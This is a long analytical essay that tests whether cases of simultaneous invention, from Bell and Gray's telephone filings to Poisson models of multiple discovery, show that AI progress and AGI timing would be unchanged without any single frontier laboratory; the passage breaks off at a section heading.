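# Simultaneous invention as evidence that AI progress is overdetermined

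## The argument from repeated discovery to inevitable AI

Simultaneous invention, or multiple discovery, happens when two or more people make the same discovery independently. Scholars have collected examples for well over a century. They usually conclude that inventors matter less than their fame suggests, because if a famous inventor had died young, someone else would have made the same discovery at about the same time. Some people now apply this reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). They think AI would have advanced at about the same pace whoever built it, and that no single company made much difference to when the most powerful systems arrive.

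### Two filings on one day

The telephone is the stock example. On 14 February 1876 the US Patent Office received two descriptions of a device for sending speech along a wire by varying the electrical resistance of a circuit. Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf in Boston and an amateur inventor, filed a patent application. A few hours later Elisha Gray, a professional inventor who had held telegraph patents since 1867, filed only a caveat, a formal notice that he had an idea he intended to turn into a working machine. Neither man had yet sent intelligible speech. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell 1981) dates Bell's sketch of the liquid-filled transmitter to 9 March, 24 days after the filing. The Patent Office had already issued Bell's patent on 7 March, according to the National Archives' *Drawing for Improvements in Telegraphy*.

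A *multiple* is a discovery that two or more people or groups make *independently*, meaning that none of them learned the result, or its decisive idea, from another. A *singleton* is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or group ever made. The telephone counts as a multiple, though not a clear-cut one. Bell heard about Gray's experiments with audible-frequency currents in the spring of 1874 and immediately began working faster. By 1875 each man suspected the other of spying. It is still unclear where Bell got the variable-resistance idea, or when the paragraph describing it went into his patent application, and Hounshell does not address that dispute. Even on the charitable assumption that neither man took the key idea from the other, Gray's work sped Bell up, so without Gray, Bell might have been slower too.

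People who cite the coincidence tend to leave out what Gray did next. His attorney wrote to his backer, a dental manufacturer named Samuel White, that a full application filed the next morning could still hold up Bell's patent, but advised against filing one. White wanted Gray to work on the multiplex telegraph, a way to send many messages down one wire, because he saw more money in it. Gray agreed and dropped the matter. He had written the previous October that a talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present", and he still thought its commercial value limited after watching Bell demonstrate one in June 1876. So Gray had the idea, the skill and the funding to develop the telephone, but he didn't much want to. Without Bell, he would have had a clear path to a patent on something that he and White both regarded as a distraction. Somebody would probably have developed the telephone eventually,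 but it is much harder to say how soon, and the shared filing date doesn't help us estimate that.

### How the argument grew

In *The Superorganic*, the American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber (1917) made a bold version of the argument. He cited the telephone, oxygen, natural selection, anaesthetics and many other cases as evidence that a civilisation produces its discoveries regardless of who is alive in it. Three scientists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity within weeks of one another in 1900, and Kroeber was certain that without them others would have announced the laws within another year, though he gave no evidence for that timing. He also reasoned that because Alfred Russel Wallace was close behind Charles Darwin in discovering natural selection, others must have been close behind Wallace, but two people are weak evidence for that conclusion.

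In *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?*, the linguist Edward Sapir objected to Kroeber's choice of examples. Sapir allowed that the growth of knowledge has a certain inevitability, which makes inventions and scientific theories the easy cases for someone who wants to play down the role of individuals. Law and politics are harder cases, and he asked whether the courts of New Orleans would work as they do if Napoleon had never lived. An AI company belongs to both categories, since it makes discoveries and is also an institution with a budget, a strategy and a few people in charge.

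*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases of simultaneous invention and concludes that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons, so the singletons are what need explaining. Some discoveries look like singletons partly because scientists abandon work when they hear that someone else has finished it, leaving no record of the duplicate.

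Merton's version has two qualifications that matter a good deal for AI. First, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he called discoveries virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated *and* an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Gray had the knowledge and the tools, but his attention was elsewhere. Second, in his 1961 paper, Merton treated a scientist of genius as equivalent to a considerable array of less talented ones. Others could do the great scientist's work, but it would take many of them or a lot of time.

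The technology writer Kevin Kelly brought the argument to general readers. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, he wrote, "If inventor X does not produce it, inventor Y will," but admitted that a real proof would require running history again. *What Technology Wants* (Kelly, 2010) repeats the telephone story, but has Gray filing three hours before Bell, the reverse of Hounshell's order. In October 2025, three founders of Mechanize, a startup that works on automating jobs, applied the argument to AI. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) cites Bell and Gray, quotes Merton on singletons, and concludes that AI able to replace human workers entirely is coming whatever anyone now decides.

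### The technology and the laboratories

Nearly all current AI consists of neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error and changes each number slightly to reduce that error. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Scaling means improving a model by making it larger and training it with more data and compute, which is very expensive. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

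A frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains models near the highest capability of its time. Three of them had founders who gave the safe development of advanced AI as a main reason for starting: DeepMind, which began in London in 2010 and which Google bought in 2014; OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in December 2015; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff set up in 2021. These three can be called "safety-motivated laboratories", a term that describes why the founders said they were starting, not how safely anyone has behaved since. The inevitability argument matters to them because it bears on whether people who worried about AGI helped to bring it closer. If AGI would have come at the same time anyway, they gained influence over its development without speeding it up.

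### The argument, step by step

Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Important discoveries are usually multiples.
2. So each important discovery had backup discoverers, who would have made it soon afterwards if the actual discoverer had not.
3. So no single discoverer was needed.
4. The advances behind modern AI are discoveries of this kind.
5. So removing OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would not have delayed AGI.

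The evidence that discoveries are usually multiples comes from catalogues like Ogburn and Thomas's and from surveys of how often scientists have been beaten to a result. A catalogue can show that there are many multiples, but not that they are the normal case. Showing that they reflect ripeness would take further evidence, since many people working on many problems will sometimes make the same discovery by chance.

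Most of the problems are in step 2. It changes "usually" to "each", and "someone else also did it" to "someone else would have done it soon". Mendel's discovery counts as a multiple, but he published in 1865 and the rediscoverers came 35 years later, in 1900. The best evidence on this step comes from what fields did after losing a scientist to death, war or isolation.

Even if that step is sound for individual people, it doesn't follow for a laboratory, which employs hundreds of researchers, some of whom could presumably have made one another's discoveries. Much depends on whether "removing" a laboratory means removing only the organisation or its researchers too, and people who use the argument rarely say which they mean. If OpenAI had never opened, most of its researchers would have worked elsewhere, quite possibly on neural networks at Google or a university.

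Determining whether AI's advances are discoveries of the same kind requires checking the publication record for who published which technique, when, and whether the second group had seen the first group's work. A rival that ships a similar product six months later may have reinvented it or copied it. If the rival copied it, the second product is not evidence that the advance would have happened without the first.

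The final step also holds only if ideas set the pace of progress. If compute and money set it, a laboratory's main contribution might be persuading investors to spend, or showing competitors that a large and expensive model is worth building. The relevant evidence here is how AI companies have behaved, especially in response to each other's releases, rather than a list of theorems that were discovered twice.

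### Overdetermination and backups

People who make this argument often say that AI progress is overdetermined. An outcome is *overdetermined* when it has enough separate causes or backups that removing any one of them would not have prevented or much delayed it. This can happen in two ways. Both causes may act at once, as when two people push a stalled car and each is strong enough to move it alone. Or one cause may act while another is held in reserve, as when one person pushes and a friend stands by, willing to take over if needed. Philosophers call the second case preemption, because one cause acts before the backup does.

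The argument about laboratories depends on a backup cause. When OpenAI trained a particular model first, no other company was training that same model. The argument is that another company was ready to take OpenAI's place and would have done so if necessary. This is harder to establish than two causes acting together, because the backup never acts and we have to judge what it would have done.

A multiple is decent evidence that a second party *could* have made the discovery, but whether that party would have pursued it is a separate question. Gray is one example, and the transistor is another. Two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor two months after the team at Bell Labs. According to Kelly, Westinghouse saw no home market for transistors and closed the laboratory. The Paris laboratory could have replaced Bell Labs as the inventor of the transistor,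 but it would have been a rather poor replacement in starting the industry that followed.

Progress is overdetermined only if another cause would also have remained in place without the first. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar people building similar systems, but Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If OpenAI had not been founded in 2015, Anthropic would not have existed in 2021, at least not in anything like its present form, so the two should not be counted as independent causes.

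### Whether, when and in what form

Calling a technology "inevitable" can mean that it will appear at some point, that it will appear at a particular time, or that it will take a particular form. Even if a technology is certain to appear, its timing and form could still vary a lot.

Kelly cites a count of 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, and concludes that the electric bulb was inevitable but Edison's particular version was not. His best example is from wartime nuclear physics, where six teams isolated by secrecy each derived an essential formula for calculating the critical mass of a chain reaction, though with different notation and assumptions. Four teams treated the formula as mere theory and made little use of it. The other two built it into their experiments, and one of them made the bomb. The formula was nearly inevitable, but it was not inevitable which team would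 build the bomb.

Kelly is less precise about timing. He holds that the laser, the transistor and the microphone were inevitable in *roughly* the era in which they appeared. If AGI is inevitable in the same sense, it might come in 2030 or in 2045, so someone could accept everything Kelly writes and still believe that OpenAI moved the date by five years. That difference is what matters to anyone asking whether the safety-motivated laboratories hastened AGI. Kroeber tied Mendel's laws to a single year. A claim of that precision would settle the question, but he didn't support his.

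### What the Mechanize essay establishes

Barnett and colleagues go further than Kelly, arguing that people will end up with much the same technologies whatever they choose now, and will get them "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way". They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley. They cite two cases of simultaneous invention as evidence. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult each found the same process for making aluminium in 1886, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle reportedly first ran their jet engines a month apart in 1937. They also cite the resemblances between Aztec and Spanish society, and an estimate that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, followed soon after the compute for it became available.

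The essay also addresses the obvious counterexamples. It argues that countries could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and human cloning because its benefits would take decades to show, but that nobody can hold back a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. That restriction is sensible, but the argument then rests mostly on incentives and barely needs cases of simultaneous invention such as Bell and Gray. If AI that replaces workers is possible and hugely profitable, it is hard to believe that every company and government would leave it alone forever. The essay therefore makes a respectable case that such AI will be built, but a much weaker one about what form it will take, since even Kelly, who shares the essay's general view, thinks the details could easily have gone otherwise.

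One reply to the essay is that a handful of people and events have most of the influence on history. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. If he had followed protocol, there might have been a nuclear war. This reply works well against the idea that the whole course of history is fixed, but less well against the claim about inventions, because a discovery that one person misses can still be made by someone else the next year, whereas a missile launch can't be undone. Movable type supports the reply better, because the same technology appeared twice and its effects depended on where it appeared. It existed in China centuries before Gutenberg but changed far less there, plausibly because a printer needed thousands of characters instead of a few dozen letters.

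Together with Merton's remark on genius, the point about unequal weight also bears on speed. If a few groups produce most of a field's advances, losing one of them could slow the field badly even if someone else could have made each advance, so "somebody else would have done it" and "it would have taken longer" can both be true. This is only a possibility, and Petrov is not evidence that AI research is in fact that concentrated.

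Barnett and colleagues more or less grant this. They write that barriers and bans "will only delay the inevitable", and they allow that delaying a transformative technology may be possible even where forgoing it is not. This does little harm to their claim that full automation will come in the end, but it leaves little support for the view that individual laboratories don't affect the timing. If deliberate steering can change the date, then physics and economics do not fix it, and the absence of a leading laboratory might change it as well. Their own conclusion depends on the date being changeable, since they argue that it is desirable to *accelerate* automation and finish by advertising for engineers to help. If a startup's new hires can bring the date forward, it is difficult to see why the disappearance of OpenAI could not have pushed it back.

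Belief in inevitability may itself affect the pace of AI development. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examine the view that continued AI development is bound to transform society, and point out that people who hold this view face competitive pressure to be first. A company that expects its rivals to build AGI regardless has a reason to hurry, and its rivals have a reason to hurry when they see it doing so.

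## How often discoveries are made more than once

The argument that AI is inevitable starts from the claim that important discoveries are usually "multiples", meaning that more than one person makes them independently. Estimates of how often this happens range from about one in five thousand discoveries to "almost all", partly because people have counted different things. The most famous counts can't be used to calculate a rate.

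### Catalogues have no denominator

Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 cases and remarked, as quoted on the website Heleo, that the list "could be extended considerably by further research". By 1961 Merton had more than 260. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* he wrote of thousands, and he defined multiples broadly, including cases where a scientist unknowingly repeats what someone else found years earlier.

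People who compile these lists look for coincidences and record the ones they find, but nobody keeps a matching list of discoveries made only once, so the lists can't show what share of discoveries were multiples. If the period that Ogburn and Thomas covered produced 300 discoveries of comparable size, about half were multiples. If it produced 30,000, the share was one in two hundred. Their catalogue is consistent with either total, and making it longer doesn't help unless somebody also counts the discoveries made only once.

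The catalogues also leave out the people who tried and failed. Merton pointed out that we ordinarily know who made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the same problem without solving it. Two successes in two attempts would suggest an easy problem, whereas two in forty would suggest that the field might have missed the solution for some time if a few people had been working on something else. He thought this mattered for funding, because if funders cut "duplicate" grants until only one or two groups remained on a problem, its solution could become "anything but inevitable". The catalogues also omit every *nullton*, a discovery that was possible in a period but that nobody made.

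Merton also took scientists' concern for priority as a sign that singletons were "merely forestalled multiples", as Brooke explains in the *London Review of Books*. On this view, researchers hurry because they know somebody else is close. But fear of being beaten is poor evidence of how often it happens, so it is better to ask researchers how often they have been beaten.

### Collisions in ordinary research

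In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy's review of the research, reports that 63% said this had happened at least once in their careers, and 16% said it had happened more than once. Only 1.2% said that someone had already anticipated them on their current project. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through their project, and doubles this figure to estimate a risk of about 2.5% per project.

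These results agree better than they seem to. A scientist who takes on forty projects in a career, with a 2.5% risk of losing the race on each, has a 64% chance of losing at least one. So most scientists may have lost a race even though it rarely happens on any one project. Estimating how many *discoveries* are multiples requires something like the rate per project, which is much lower.

Both numbers depend on what respondents counted as the same result. An anxious researcher may think a paper anticipated his when the two only overlap, and one who never sees an earlier paper with the same result won't report it. The halfway assumption is also a guess.

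Hill and Stein avoided relying on memory by using the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Structural biologists work out these shapes from the way protein crystals scatter X-rays. They normally deposit a finished structure before publishing, and the archive typically keeps it confidential until the paper appears. The archive therefore has records of work that teams completed before seeing each other's results. For 1999 to 2017, Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

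This is about as close to a census as anyone has come, but it covers only one field. That field is unusual because proteins have names, so two teams can easily tell that they are working on the same one. The count also misses every team that heard about a rival and stopped before depositing anything. Teams that had already finished don't seem to drop out of the count this way. Clancy reports that most teams that lost the race still published, and that they got only about 20% fewer citations than the winners.

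Evolutionary medicine borrows many of its ideas from other fields, so Painter and colleagues used it to study how often people borrow the same idea at the same time. They built a dictionary of technical words from the field's papers between 1991 and 2006, then identified new technical words from 2007 to 2011 that appeared again in a later year. Of these 3,488 words, 197 (5.6%) entered the field through more than one paper in the same year. Clancy considers this too high, because one author may have published two papers containing the same new word, and suggests 2% to 3% instead. That correction seems to be based on the other studies rather than this one. A shared word is also weak evidence of independence, since two authors may have picked it up at the same conference.

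When two papers report the same finding, later authors tend to cite them together in one bracket. Bikard searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for pairs that were regularly cited this way, and found 10,927. The paired papers have very similar wording, and journals often printed them back to back in one issue, which is a way of acknowledging that the discoveries were simultaneous. PubMed held 29.3 million papers, so dividing pairs by papers gives a naive rate of a few hundredths of one per cent.

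That rate is surely too low, because a pair can enter the data only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three papers that cite both are available in full text. Most of the 29.3 million papers may never have had a chance of qualifying. Clancy argues that the true rate is still well under 3% as long as at least one paper in a hundred was eligible. His arithmetic is slightly off, since one in a hundred is 293,000 papers, and 10,927 pairs among them comes to 3.7%. The eligible share would have to be several times larger for the rate to fall well below 3%. It may well be that large, but he has no figure for it.

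### Collisions at the Patent Office

Estimates from patents are lower still. Until 2013 the United States awarded patents to the first to invent rather than the first to file. When two parties claimed substantively the same invention, the Patent Office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy treats every decision as a true case of simultaneous invention, divides the total by the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same years, and gets a rate of 0.02%.

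The 0.02% is roughly the share of patents that two inventors were both willing to fight over, which is a very strict measure of simultaneous invention. An inventor who backs off early, as Gray did in 1876, may never appear in these records, and neither will one who sees a rival's product and decides not to file. The measure is too loose in one respect, because it includes the 3.5% of decisions that found no interference and some others that ended when a party settled or gave up.

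Clancy also estimates how often people reinvent something that has already been patented. Cotropia and Schwartz followed 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007, and found that examiners later cited about 14% of them to reject someone else's application for lack of novelty. Many of those applicants only had to narrow a claim, so Clancy adjusts the figure using separate data from Frakes and Wasserman. In that data, examiners raised a novelty objection against 56% of applications, and 32% of applications never became patents. Even if all of those failed for lack of novelty, only 57% of the objections prevented a patent. Applying that share to the 14% means that at most 8% of patents were reinvented over about ten years.

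It is unclear how many of these people were working independently. The Patent Office used to keep applications secret until it granted them, but it later began publishing most of them 18 months after filing. If applicants had been duplicating each other's inventions because they couldn't see each other's filings, earlier publication should have prevented most of the duplication. Lück and colleagues found that it prevented only 5% to 15%. The rest of the applicants could have looked up the earlier invention. Some presumably never searched and reinvented it honestly, while others may have tried to get a lightly altered copy past an examiner. The 8% also leaves out the many would-be inventors who search, find the patent and drop the idea. Clancy rightly hesitates to put much weight on the figure.

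### Historic inventions

Most papers and patents matter very little, so the rate of multiple discovery across all of them may be a poor guide to inventions like the telephone or the transistor. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) looks only at famous inventions. Potter started with Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which requires an effect on history that was "profound, global, and enduring". He kept the roughly 190 entries from 1800 to 1970, a period with decent records, and searched the history of each for other inventors. Because the list wasn't compiled to show coincidences, he could use it to estimate how often major inventions are made more than once.

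Potter sorted the parallels into three categories:

- *Descriptions.* Someone else had set out the idea, with a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. When Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, it emerged that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, though he almost certainly couldn't have built one with the materials of the time.
- *Serious attempts.* Someone else had tried to make the thing on a workable principle, even if the attempt failed. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to synthesise ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, as Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch did, but only Haber and Bosch succeeded.
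- *Successes and near-successes.* Someone else got it to work, or nearly did. Edison and Joseph Swan both made light bulbs, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959.

Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55%) had a parallel of some kind. In 72 cases (38%) more than one party succeeded or came close. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries who did not know of one another. The overall share of multiples changed little between 1800 and 1970, and it was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and other inventions.

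The 38% is the more useful number for an argument about backups. Lilienfeld's patent shows that the idea of a transistor was available early, but he could not have replaced Bell Labs. A serious attempt that failed is better evidence, because the person might have succeeded with more time, though nobody knows how much more. Potter found even the telephone, the best-known multiple, hard to classify. He thought Gray's work could plausibly count as either a description or a serious attempt, so the telephone may not belong among the successes.

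Potter also tried to exclude copies. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both learned to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after he got a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked backwards from it. In England, Peter Durand apparently just patented Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food. Some cases can't be settled. Werner von Siemens had access to a publication about Fyodor Pirotsky's electric tram, but nobody knows whether he took the idea from it. Potter generally accepted the literature's judgment that two efforts were independent, and he did not exclude inventors merely because they knew others were working on the same problem.

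Even honest inventors may not know whether they drew on someone else's work. Merton quotes Sigmund Freud's remark that careful investigation turns up "hidden and long-forgotten sources" behind ideas that had seemed original. Some of the 105 parallels therefore probably depended on one another, which would make the share of inventions with a fully independent backup lower than Potter's figures by an unknown amount.

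### When two inventions count as the same

A more basic complaint is that loose descriptions make different inventions count as multiples. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that the catalogues name whole classes of inventions rather than particular ones, and the historian Edward Constant developed the point using the example of the steam turbine.

Whether the steam turbine counts as a simultaneous invention depends on how narrowly it is described. Charles Parsons usually gets the credit for inventing it in 1884, but Potter notes that Gustaf de Laval had invented a different type in 1882. De Laval let the steam expand all at once through a nozzle, so that a very fast jet struck a single wheel. The wheel had to spin extremely fast, which suited small machines. Parsons spread the expansion over many rows of blades, each taking a little of the energy, which lowered the speed and let engineers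 build very large turbines for power stations. Two people invented "the steam turbine" two years apart, but de Laval did not invent "a turbine that extracts the energy in many small steps", so under that description the two men made different inventions. Someone who wants to know what would have happened to electricity generation without Parsons needs the narrower description, because de Laval's machine was a poor substitute.

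The economist Don Patinkin argued that a thinker should get credit for discovering a theory only if it was central to what he was trying to say. Merton records a case that would probably fail this test. Freud said that the writer Josef Popper-Lynkeus had independently discovered the essential part of Freud's theory of dreams and put it in a story. The idea was that dreams look absurd because something in the mind is struggling for expression while other forces oppose it. It seems unlikely that the story would have given psychiatry a theory of dreams without Freud's work.

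An invention can also be defined too narrowly. With enough detail every invention is unique, so multiples disappear by definition, and we learn nothing about whether any inventor was dispensable. A reasonable rule is to describe an invention by what later work needed from it. Power stations needed a turbine that could be made very large, but either man's machine would have served an engineer who only wanted to show that steam could drive a wheel directly.

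The choice of time window has a similar effect. Merton and Potter count discoveries made decades apart, whereas Hagstrom's question about current projects and Hill and Stein's archive capture only overlaps between teams working at roughly the same time. Some of the gap between 3% and 55% comes from using a longer window, and Clancy's attempt to project the yearly rates over twenty years is an estimate of delay. Sources disagree even on the dates of well-studied cases. Potter says Whittle's jet engine first ran in 1939 and von Ohain's in 1938, whereas Barnett and colleagues date both to 1937.

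### Ideas that people could see coming

Definitions and time windows probably explain only part of the gap. Clancy and Potter both think the importance of the problem explains much of the rest. If a problem plainly matters, more people work on it, so two of them are more likely to solve it at about the same time. A paper picked at random has few competitors because few people care about its subject.

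Hill and Stein tested this on proteins in a companion paper. They predicted how many citations each structure would receive, using only facts available before anyone started work, such as how many papers already discussed the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted far more teams. The most popular cluster of related proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median cluster. Because the predictions relied on facts that predate the work, a discovery's later fame can't explain the crowding.

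Most of Clancy's other evidence measures importance after the discovery. Papers on proteins with several discoverers got 26 citations over the next five years, against 17 for proteins with one. Hagstrom's more highly cited scientists were more likely to say that someone had anticipated them, even after allowing for how much they published. Patent examiners were more likely to cite valuable patents against later applicants. These findings fit the idea that important work attracts rivals. But a second team may also draw attention to a result, and people have heard of valuable patents and want to copy them.

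Clancy expects a good deal of redundancy when people can see an idea's importance in advance. Lamps were causing fires in mines, so anyone could tell that a safe lamp would be valuable, and many inventors tried to make one. Hardly anyone could have foreseen what electrical induction would lead to. Clancy suspects that science is fragile in such cases, where few people are trying and, if one of them gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else makes the discovery, however important it is.

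Potter has a partial reply. His list includes inventions of both sorts, such as the safety lamp and electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiples is still high. He admits that this is weak evidence because he did not divide the list, which he thinks would be very difficult. If 60 of the 190 inventions looked important only in hindsight, and none of those 60 had a parallel, Potter would still have found 105 multiples as long as 81% of the other 130 had one. Induction is evidence against a split this extreme, since Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry each discovered it at about the same time, but one case doesn't establish a rate. A list of historic inventions also can't include an unforeseen idea that everybody missed, which is the possibility that should worry us most.

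The legal scholar Mark Lemley goes much further than Potter. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, he writes that surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies show that two or more teams invented "almost all" of them independently and at nearly the same time. Hill and Stein's 2.9% isn't enough to dismiss this claim, because Lemley is talking about significant technologies. The abandoned work that leaves no record also supports his case somewhat.

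Potter found no parallel for about 85 of his 190 inventions, even though he counted bare descriptions and failed attempts and allowed gaps of decades. The claim that "almost all" inventions had parallels could be right only if nearly all of those 85 had rivals whose records are missing. About half seems a fairer estimate for historic inventions, and closer to two in five if the rival must have got the invention to work or come close. The claim that important discoveries are usually multiples is therefore just about defensible on a loose definition, but the argument's next step, that *each* important discovery had a backup, is not.

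Lemley is more persuasive about the exceptions. He writes that when an invention really did have only one inventor, the reason was often an accident or an experimental error rather than a deliberate effort to invent. This fits Clancy's suspicion. Teams can't race to have the same accident the way they race for the same protein, so the discoveries nobody was looking for are the most likely to have only one discoverer.

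## Whether repeated discovery could be chance

For about two in five historic inventions, somebody besides the credited inventor got the invention to work or came close. Kroeber and Merton attributed such coincidences to ripeness, the idea that somebody is bound to make a discovery once its time has come. Chance could also explain them. When many people try many things, each with a small chance of success, two of them will occasionally succeed at the same thing, even if no particular discovery was bound to happen.

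The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Creativity in Science*, calls ripeness the "zeitgeist" view and considers it strikingly incompatible with chance. Penicillin is hard for this view to explain, because Alexander Fleming wasn't looking for it. But Simonton also gives an anecdote that supports the view. Over lunch, the psychologist Herbert Simon told eight applied mathematicians that he had data that followed a straight line at small values and an exponential curve at large ones, and asked if they could suggest one smooth formula for the whole range. Within minutes, five of them had arrived at Max Planck's formula for the radiation of a black body, which had earned Planck a Nobel Prize.

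At those odds, eight people would all miss the formula only about once in 2,500 lunches, so the discovery was almost certain. But Simon had picked the problem and described how the formula behaves at both extremes, and a researcher in an open field doesn't get that help.

### Blindfolded apple pickers

A single probability model can include both ripeness and chance. Suppose 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of finding an idea during some period. On average, one of them finds it, but there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that nobody does, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and an 18% chance that exactly two do.

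The Poisson distribution gives almost the same figures without anyone having to know how many people were trying. Write μ (the Greek letter mu) for the average number of discoverers per idea. Then the share of ideas that exactly *k* people find is

e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is *k* multiplied by every smaller whole number, so that 3! is 6. The formula works when many people each have a small, independent chance. For μ = 1 it gives 37% of ideas that nobody finds, 37% with one discoverer, 18% with two and 6% with three.

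The historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied this model to multiples in 1963. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching up at random for one of a thousand ripe apples on a tree. About 368 apples have one man's hand on them, 184 have two men's, 61 have three men's, and another 368 have none.

An idea is ripe in the strong sense if somebody is practically certain to find it, which requires a high μ. At μ = 3, people miss only 5% of ideas, and 84% of the ideas they find are multiples. The case for inevitability depends on μ being about that high, but multiples also occur at much lower values, so their existence doesn't show that μ is high enough.

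In *Abstracts 1-199*, a set of summaries of his own papers, Simonton reports finding in 1978 that the Poisson distribution could predict almost all of the variation in the lists of multiples compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail completely and that progress is "to a large measure indeterminate". A year later he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare chance, zeitgeist and genius as explanations. He looked at how many multiples had two discoverers, three and so on, and at how a scientist's eminence related to taking part in multiples and to making a discovery first. Chance explained the data best, followed by zeitgeist.

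The good fit is only limited evidence, because many curves would fit these data. Lists of multiples start at two discoverers, and the number of cases falls quickly as the number of discoverers rises. The lists also leave out singletons and *nulltons* (possible discoveries that nobody made), which matter most for judging whether discoveries were inevitable.

### Two estimates of what people missed

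The model can still give an estimate of the number of nulltons from a count of multiples. The two estimates below use Merton's and Potter's counts, though neither man made the calculation.

In the Poisson formula, the number of ideas with three discoverers divided by the number with two is μ/3. The usual breakdown of Merton's 264 multiples has 179 with two discoverers and 51 with three. That makes μ about 0.85, so the share of findable ideas that nobody found, e^(−μ), is about 43%.

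Potter's list needs a different formula, because it includes inventions with only one inventor. The share of discovered ideas with two or more discoverers is 1 − μ/(e^μ − 1). Potter counted 72 such cases among roughly 190 inventions, or 38%, which requires a μ of about 0.89. At that value, nobody would have found about 41% of the ideas available to discover.

| Discoverers per idea | μ = 0.89 | μ = 1 | μ = 3 |
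|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 37% | 5% |
| One | 37% | 37% | 15% |
| Two | 16% | 18% | 22% |
| Three | 5% | 6% | 22% |
| Four or more | 1% | 2% | 35% |
| Multiples, as a share of ideas found | 38% | 42% | 84% |

Either way, roughly four in ten findable ideas went unfound in the period, though somebody may have found them later. If μ is 0.89, most discoveries are singletons, and they need no explanation beyond the small number of people who succeeded. Merton was therefore wrong to say that singletons were what needed explaining.

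The close agreement between the two estimates is not very reassuring. The calculation assumes that Merton was as likely to notice a discovery with two discoverers as one with three. He probably noticed those with three more easily, because a third discoverer leaves another set of papers and perhaps another priority dispute. Simonton, too, thought that the lists might greatly underestimate the number of multiples, particularly those with few discoverers. If Merton caught every triple but only half of the pairs, the true μ was about 0.43, and people missed 65% of the possible discoveries.

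The discoveries with four or more discoverers give a different estimate again. The list has 34 of them, but a μ of 0.85 would produce about 13. Getting 34 from the same number of pairs takes a μ of about 1.3, which would mean people missed only 27%. The estimate of the share missed therefore ranges from 27% to 65%, depending on which part of the catalogue one uses.

Potter's list is a better sample, but it covers only famous inventions, so his 38% may be far too high for typical ideas.

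### Different histories with the same multiples

Simonton's later work further undermines these estimates. In 1986 he ran six computer simulations of discovery, all based on attempts that succeed with some probability. He then added complications, including exhaustion, communication of both successes and failures, and differences in how likely attempts were to succeed. The simulations all produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of nulltons.

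Suppose that besides the ideas people worked on, there were another thousand that nobody in the period tried. These would add a thousand nulltons and no multiples, so Merton's list would be unchanged. We therefore can't tell from counts of multiples alone how much people missed. The figure of four in ten rests on the assumption that the missed ideas had as many people pursuing them, on average, as the ones that somebody found, and we can't check that from a list of successes.

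The simple Poisson model also ignores communication between researchers. In 1983, the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner made communication central to a rival model. In their model, each discovery makes another discovery of the same thing less likely, because other people hear about it and stop trying. Statisticians call this negative contagion.

This matters for inevitability because a field can have very few multiples and plenty of backups. Suppose an idea would have three discoverers on average if nobody heard about anyone else's work. If news travelled instantly, everyone would stop after the first success and the idea could never become a multiple, but the chance that somebody finds it would still be 95%.

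Only 2.9% of the proteins in the shared archive had more than one independent discoverer. Under the Poisson formula, that gives a μ of about 0.06, which would imply that researchers missed 94% of the proteins they could have solved. A likelier explanation for at least part of that gap is that teams saw someone else's published structure and switched to another protein.

Simonton answered Brannigan and Wanner with simulations. When he added communication to the model, the distribution of multiples stayed the same, so the distribution isn't evidence that communication was at work. But this doesn't show that communication was unimportant, and we know from other evidence that scientists drop projects when they hear that someone has finished them. This negative contagion can't be the only factor, because on its own it should make discoveries with many discoverers rarer than the Poisson model predicts,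 and Merton's list has too many of them for that.

### A few safe ideas and many fragile ones

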